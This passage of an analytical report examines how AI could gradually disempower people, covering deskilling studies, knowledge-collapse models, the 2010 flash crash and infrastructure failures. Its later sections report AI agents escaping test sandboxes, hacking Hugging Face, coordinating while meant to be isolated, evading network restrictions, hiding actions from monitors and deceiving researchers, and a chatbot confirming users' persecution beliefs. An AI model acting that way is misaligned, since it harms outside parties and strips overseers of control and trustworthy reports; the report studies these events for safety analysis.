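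OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account, according to the iXBT report, saying that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas. Some researchers working on early training had developed ideas jointly with an AI agent. One thought he was still better than AI at knowing which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure that this would last.

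Evidence from outside the AI industry is older and thinner. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of the firms surveyed already used AI. Of those uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates today's agents, so the 2% may well have grown, but it shows that firms can adopt AI widely while rarely giving it full authority over decisions. It also relied on the firms' own descriptions, so a firm could count a loan officer with four minutes for each file as human involvement.

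Institutions can also give final authority to a system that is not very capable. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let MiDAS, a computer system that was primitive by 2026 standards, accuse claimants of fraud with no human review. When the agency later checked 22,427 of these decisions, it found that 93% were wrong. A forecast based on capability would not have predicted this, because the agency's choice to use MiDAS depended on budgets and on how little power claimants had to object.

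Hardly anyone knows how many hiring decisions software makes. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish an audit of any automated tool that replaces or substantially assists human judgement in hiring. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The others might have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition, a judgement the law largely leaves to them.

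### The tasks AI cannot do

Many economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit how much it speeds up work overall. Suppose a loan officer spends an hour on each application, 45 minutes on the accounts and 15 on meeting the business owner. If AI does the accounts instantly, she can handle four applications an hour. Improving the AI further wouldn't raise that number, because each meeting would still take 15 minutes.

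If AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, the whole job gets done 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. However large *k* grows, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − *s*), which is four when AI does three quarters of the work and ten when it does nine tenths.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When machines make something very cheap, people buy more of it, but its share of their spending usually falls. Farm machinery made food cheap, for example, and households in rich countries now spend a much smaller part of their income on it. Spending shifts to whatever machines still can't do. If the same happened with AI, people could still earn a large share of national income long after AI had taken over most tasks, because the remaining tasks would become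 so valuable.

Anthropic may already be an example of how a large gain for individuals can become a modest one for the company. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If both figures were right, the effect would be the same as if about half the work had become 12 times faster and the rest had not changed. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the figures only illustrate how this could happen.

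Even the 1.9 is uncertain, since METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

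The bottleneck argument would weaken most obviously if AI learned to do the remaining tasks. Under the formula, the largest gains would then come last. Going from 90% to 95% of the work doubles the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20, and at 100% the limit disappears. Years of modest effects would therefore be poor evidence that the effects will stay modest. The large change also comes late in the model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, where wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

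METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a "naive extrapolation" leaves less than a year before AI could fully take over its own improvement. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR's November tests suggest that judgement might be one such bottleneck, since choosing what to research is harder to check than whether a program runs.

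A firm can also remove a bottleneck by dropping the task instead of automating it. The bank, for example, could stop meeting owners. Its decisions might get slightly worse, but if borrowers preferred an answer in seconds to a better-informed one next week, its rivals would have to follow. The argument assumes that people can't easily do without the human part, which is more plausible for surgery or childcare than for small loans.

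Finally, the bottleneck argument is about work, but authority over decisions can pass to AI separately. The bank might keep officers to meet the owners and type up their impressions, while the system decides who gets the money. Those officers would have no say in any particular loan, but they could still stop the lending by refusing to hold the meetings, for as long as the bank thought the meetings were worth having.

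## Whether people who delegate can take the work back

A bank that regrets handing its lending to AI can undo the decision if it can still find people who know how to judge a borrower. Otherwise, it has to keep the system, however poor the results. Similarly, a society that delegates its work to AI may go through a bad period, but this would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never take the work back.

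Benjamin Boudreaux describes three obstacles to taking decisions back from AI, the first of which is that people lose the skill to make them. In Michigan, people still knew how to assess an unemployment claim, so the state's unemployment agency could discover that most of its automated fraud decisions were wrong.

### How a skill disappears

Loan officers who accept an AI system's recommendations all day get less practice, and their own judgement may fade, which researchers call deskilling. Their bank also hires fewer trainees, because the simple applications trainees used to learn on are the easiest to automate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experts. Once the experienced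 officers retire, nobody at the bank can tell whether the system's decisions are good.

Delay makes recovery much harder. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers with 30-year careers and evenly spaced retirements, and it stops hiring trainees. After 20 years, about 33 remain. If they put off retirement and each trains two people, the bank can be back to full strength in five years. After 29 years, about three remain. Even if they also put off retirement, and everyone they train goes on to train others at the same rate, rebuilding takes more than 15 years. This is why the fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations matters, even though it is small so far.

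Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, is a separate problem. It can begin on the first day, before any skill has faded. People who have stopped paying attention can start again at once, without the relearning they would need if they had forgotten how to do the job.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from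 the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were an estimated 31% lower after AI arrived.

These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten their skills in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, also thought over-reliance was partly to blame. If they are right, the study mostly measured reduced attention rather than lost skill.

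The study also has a serious weakness in that the patients in the second period may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

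*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested deskilling more directly. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

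| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, but their results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The results for less experienced doctors are less informative, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

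Both studies could be right if the harm was real but reversible. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, and may have relied on it out of habit. The Norwegians knew the AI was gone and may have returned to searching as they had before.

Other results are more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies and followed doctors for three years. The doctors' unassisted detection did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted training improved doctors' later performance, though only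 six doctors took part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Some people would not mind deskilling if AI more than made up for it. Responding to the Polish study, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) summarized this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". At the Polish clinics, however, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done on their own before AI was introduced.

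### Pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments, all of which a supervisor needs to do well.

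*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a mathematical study of deskilling, cites research in which 38% to 44% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. It also says that manual skills held up well, but according to the title of one of the two papers it cites for this, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". The research is therefore more consistent about pilots' judgement than about their manual skills.

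In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft, but they put it into a stall and lacked the understanding to recognise it and recover. All 228 people on board died.

Yet flying became much safer as automation spread, so any loss of skill has killed fewer people than automation and other improvements have saved. Airlines regularly test pilots in simulators, and the US aviation regulator has recommended that pilots fly by hand more often. This practice costs money, but the risk of a crash gives airlines and regulators an obvious reason to pay for it that banks don't have.

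### People who never learn the skill

The doctors and pilots had already learned the skills that researchers worried they would lose, but students who delegate may never learn the skills they are studying. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Park and colleagues report that students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising later scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated this loss.

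Adults learning a professional skill can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster. Participants who used the assistant to understand the code learned more than those who only had it write the code.

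AI can also teach very well. In a 2025 trial at Harvard by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor designed to make them work through each problem as from an active-learning class. A bank that gives trainees AI to process applications faster has no immediate reason to design it that way.

These experiments lasted hours or weeks, so they cannot show whether people catch up later. They do suggest that the loss depends on how people use AI.

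### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

People also hand over personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the January 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

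They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might mislead that person about what lives there, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

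A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. Claude models rated the conversations. In a test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe.

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' claims that governments or criminal networks were persecuting them. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

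Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found evidence that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

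Two of their findings suggest that people might not correct the problem themselves. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among the conversations that users rated, these also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who was giving ratings could explain the increase.

Single conversations cannot show whether users are losing the ability to decide for themselves, or what happens to institutions when millions of people rely on the same system. The definition also excludes loss of skill by design. A loan officer who accepts accurate recommendations all day has true beliefs and may be acting on her values, so she would not count as disempowered even if she could no longer do the job alone. The low rates are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

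### How shared knowledge could collapse

Nobody has yet seen a society lose its knowledge to AI, so economists have modeled how it could happen. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to understand diseases and know what is wrong with her patient. When she studies the patient, she learns about the case and also adds a little to what her profession knows.

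The AI in the model gives advice only about the individual case. Its advice improves a doctor's decision today and gives her less reason to study the patient herself. She doesn't consider the loss to her profession's knowledge, because nearly all the benefit of what she would have learned would have gone to other doctors. If all doctors do the same, they produce less new knowledge while the old knowledge goes out of date. General knowledge also helps doctors make sense of individual cases, so as it shrinks, studying a case becomes less worthwhile and the next generation makes even less effort.

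In simplified notation, people choose the level of effort *e* at which

*c* · *G*(*X*) · *g*(*s* + *λe* + *A*) = *e*^(*α* − 1)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort, and the right side is its cost. *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *A* is the accuracy of the AI, and *s* is what people know about a case without studying it. *λ* is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and *c* is a constant. *G* rises with *X*, so a larger stock of general knowledge encourages effort. But *g* falls as people's information about the case improves, so more accurate AI discourages effort.

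Knowledge can collapse if people respond strongly enough to weaker incentives. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%. If knowledge is already scarce and falls to a tenth of its level, maintaining it takes about a hundredth of the effort, because there is less of it to go out of date. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to about a tenth, which is more than maintenance requires, so knowledge eventually stops shrinking. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to about a thousandth, which is too little, and knowledge shrinks towards zero.

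If the elasticity is above 4, a society with moderately accurate AI can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses regardless of the starting amount. If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, people are best off with AI of limited accuracy, provided they start with enough knowledge to avoid collapse.

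In the model, if a government suspended the AI's advice, people would start studying cases again, but their knowledge would recover only if it were still above a certain level. Below that level, people know too little for studying a case to be worth the effort, so removing the AI does not help.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the basic model, case-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge, and AI provides no general knowledge, although today's chatbots readily explain how a disease works. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the second assumption. If AI also helps people pool their knowledge, general knowledge still collapses as long as this benefit grows slowly enough. If AI discovers new general knowledge itself, as it can in fields such as mathematics where computers can check the answers, general knowledge no longer falls to zero but can still settle at a low level.

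In the model, AI's advice also stays just as accurate when people know less. If it got worse, people would have a reason to start studying again, which might stop the collapse.

Acemoglu and colleagues also do not estimate the elasticity. Four is a very strong response. Economists usually find that hours of work respond much less to pay, though people might cut back on learning more readily than on work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic. They also cite evidence that people contribute less to the programming site Stack Overflow, and to some parts of Wikipedia, now that they can ask ChatGPT. This evidence supports the first step of the argument but not the collapse. Their working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

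### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues model the loss of skill itself. They track human capability *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate *D*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

where *a* is the speed of learning and *b* the speed of forgetting. The first part is learning, which requires some existing skill and some tasks that people still do themselves. The second is forgetting through disuse. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, which makes them worse and gives them more reason to delegate. This is the "enrichment paradox": better AI can leave people less capable.

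In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as AI capability was below 0.8. It fell to 0.59 when AI capability reached 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold for this collapse at about 0.85, and it stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their assumptions. They measure AI capability by comparing AI models' scores with those of human experts on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law. By that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real and exam scores were a good guide to AI capability, the collapse should already be under way wherever people use AI widely.

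The threshold comes from the model's structure, not from an observed collapse. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis. They calibrated the speed of forgetting in each of four fields to a single observed decline, so the model was bound to fit. Some of those declines are also doubtful measures of forgetting. Bastani's students scored worse than other students, which could mean they had learned less rather than forgotten anything. The calibration treats a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill. For endoscopy it uses the Polish study, whereas the Norwegian trial would have given a rate of forgetting close to zero.

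In this model, people can always relearn a skill once they stop delegating, but relearning takes a very long time if almost nobody still has the skill. The recovery time depends partly on the 0.01 in the equation, which represents what teachers, manuals and training can restore when practical skill has nearly gone. Raising it to 0.25 cut the recovery time by almost two thirds. Park and colleagues' claim that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries to recover therefore holds only if good training has not survived. Their simulations also suggest that regular practice without AI would preserve some skill.

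### Skills people gave up safely

People have given up many skills without losing control of anything important. Few can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and most rely on calculators for long division. Sharma and colleagues cite sailors who use satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

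People have also recovered some abandoned skills. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation in the late 1990s but began teaching it again in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The Academy could resume teaching it because textbooks explained the method and other sailors had kept using it.

Supervisory judgement is harder to give up safely, because people need it to notice that something has gone wrong. A driver can see that a faulty navigation system has taken him to the wrong town, but a bank that turns away a good business gets no such sign, so it may never learn that it needs its loan officers back. Much of what those officers knew was also never written down, so the bank could not recover it from a textbook.

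Supervisors don't have to be able to do everything they supervise. A hospital board can oversee surgeons without knowing how to operate. It can compare death rates and, if something looks wrong, ask surgeons from another hospital to investigate. If an AI system does the work, a second AI system could do some of the checking, but it might share the first one's faults.

A society only needs enough people to keep practising a skill independently of the AI they may have to check. A country could let most of its banks automate lending and still be able to return the work to people if a few banks kept training loan officers. But those few banks would have to pay for the training, while their competitors would share the benefit.

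## Who can still intervene in technical and biological systems

Loan officers who still know how to judge a borrower can correct a lending system only if they learn of its mistakes and can act on them. They may have weeks to do this for small-business loans, but people may have seconds to intervene in financial markets, power grids and computer networks. An organism breeding in the wild cannot be switched off. In each case, people's control depends on who sets the system's goals, who can see what it is doing, and who can stop it in time.

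For now, people set most of AI systems' goals. Chai and Railton point out that a passenger tells a driverless car where to go and an engineer tells a coding agent what to build, while the AI works out the steps. But the car also has to make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult anyone, so choosing the goal gives people only part of the control they need.

### The flash crash of 2010

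On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. The trading programs involved were simple by today's standards and followed their owners' instructions.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the crash to one investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor could have had a trader manage the sale, but used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 9,000.

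This rule made sense when heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. That afternoon heavy trading didn't mean that, because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the program sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and that the E-mini price fell 5% in the last four and a half minutes.

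During the crash of 6 May 2010, each firm could have switched off its own program, but nobody could see the whole market in time to know that they should. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities reached the public at least 5 to 20 seconds late, so traders watching them saw outdated prices. Regulators took nearly two weeks to publish preliminary findings, which drew on data about more than 19 billion shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The full findings came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the futures regulator's list of reports (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

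The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped the fall by pausing E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. FIA, a futures industry association, says the exchange designed this pause to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. During the pause, buyers can place new orders to meet the waiting sales. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also date the rebound to that moment.

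No one can work out in five seconds what is going wrong in a market. People had control that afternoon mainly because someone had decided in advance when trading should stop.

### What circuit breakers can and cannot do

The five-second pause applied to only one type of contract. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, which they could do because a trade is an entry in records they control.

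Regulators soon required a five-minute pause in any major share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced this with limits on how far prices could move. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. In March 2020, as investors panicked about COVID-19, market-wide halts stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on four days. This gave people time to read the news and decide what to do.

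On 24 August 2015 the new rules produced nearly 1,300 trading halts, and traders struggled to value funds that held the halted shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the original five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event.

Circuit breakers suit markets unusually well. Prices show clearly when something is wrong, an exchange can stop every trader at once, and most people can manage without trading for 15 minutes. A hospital or a power grid can't simply stop while its staff investigate.

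### Infrastructure that people cannot pause

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Voltage on the grid rose too high, and power plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage up further. The final collapse took about half a minute, and restoring power took until the early hours of the next day. Although AI did not cause the blackout, the event showed that control-room staff with full authority over a grid may be able to do little about such a failure except prepare for it and repair the damage.

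Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and to help with planning. Engineers can reject a bad forecast, and conventional software still does most of the fast control. The danger would be greater if a grid became so complicated that only AI could balance it. Operators could still legally switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout.

Remote staff who supervise driverless cars have the authority to intervene but can lack the time. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated most junctions as four-way stops, as the company had intended, but sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. One person can supervise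 many cars only if few need help at the same time, and many are likely to need it at once in a citywide emergency.

When Waymo suspended its service, San Francisco managed without it. A city whose buses, deliveries and ambulances all depended on one system would have much more trouble if that system were suspended.

Safety devices can also have unexpected effects. OpenAI traced a disruption of about 30 minutes in its service to an interaction between automated systems that allocate computing capacity to its models. A protective circuit breaker had earlier paused some of their operations. According to a column in NDTV Profit, the next big crisis may come from this kind of interaction, with thousands of AI agents each doing what their designers intended, and people may then have the authority to intervene but be unable to use it. The flash crash supports that argument, though markets recovered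 within the hour.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused a failure. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might have caused them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank.

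### AI agents that escaped their tests

The clearest cases of people losing control of AI come from the companies that develop it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, they recovered records of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content they found the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages.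 About 700 of them took part in the attack.

People had given the agents the goal of doing well on a hacking test. The agents escaped control in how they pursued that goal, and they needed no goal beyond passing. The test was unusual because OpenAI was deliberately measuring hacking ability and the main model was a research prototype with reduced safeguards. It is therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's lending system would do something similar. But it shows that agents can work together in ways their developers have tried to prevent.

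OpenAI had chances to intervene earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's technical report dates the first signs of this behaviour to May and calls the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

Agents also reached outside systems while doing more ordinary work. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. In September an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to find out who wrote a blog post. The table compares how long OpenAI took to notice three incidents.

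| What the agents reached | Start | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days |
| Outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

Three incidents are too few to prove that OpenAI's monitoring improved, and the company was already watching the September agent's training run. OpenAI had trouble stopping that agent, however. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it appeared. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

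The monitoring was also less reliable than the quick alert suggests. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Sometimes an agent failed to get the information it wanted, and OpenAI's checks counted this as evidence that it had not reached the outside world at all.

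CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by models from both companies during security tests. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had found four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the two companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these claims, and neither figure is a count of successful attacks. The known harm has been limited, but companies can count only the incidents they detect, and businesses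 that use agents may detect fewer than the developers do. A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says a firm without good monitoring could easily have agents misbehaving unnoticed.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, a pause it announced in August, and delayed its largest planned training run. After the September escape, it stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

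During the second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, but OpenAI found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

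Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although the warning signs began in May. In October the two organisations reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

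OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

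The pauses are good evidence that people can still stop advanced AI. OpenAI's managers halted the training runs, and no model prevented them. They gave up weeks of progress and a planned product, a real sacrifice for a company competing with other AI developers.

But these systems were also easy to stop, because an unfinished model has no customers. Nobody lost a loan, a hospital appointment or a salary when training stopped. OpenAI's managers decided for themselves when to stop and when the danger had passed. The public could put pressure on them through newspapers, legislators and courts, and California is asking for a court order that would force the company to act. If the state wins, people outside OpenAI will have more say over the next pause.

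### From a design to a living organism

Human control over engineered organisms can fail at three points. An AI model can design an organism, but the design is only a sequence of letters until a laboratory builds it. An automated laboratory can run experiments with little human help, but people can still switch it off. Once an organism is reproducing in the wild, switching off the AI or the laboratory does not stop it.

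In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI had designed complete genomes for working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a well-studied phage that does not infect people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new phages could infect bacteria that had become resistant to the original one, which might eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics can't cure.

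People controlled every stage of this work, from choosing the goal to selecting, building and testing the designs. They had also excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the model's training data. About 95% of the designs failed, and only laboratory tests could show which ones worked. The original phage's genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with more than four million in a common gut bacterium, so this success doesn't mean that AI can design more complicated organisms.

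Building an organism also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial testing whether AI could make up for a lack of it. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI chatbots. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

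That difference is one person, with four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. A combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

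The trial is evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones might do better. The result also doesn't apply to experts, who already have the practical skill and might benefit more from AI's help with design.

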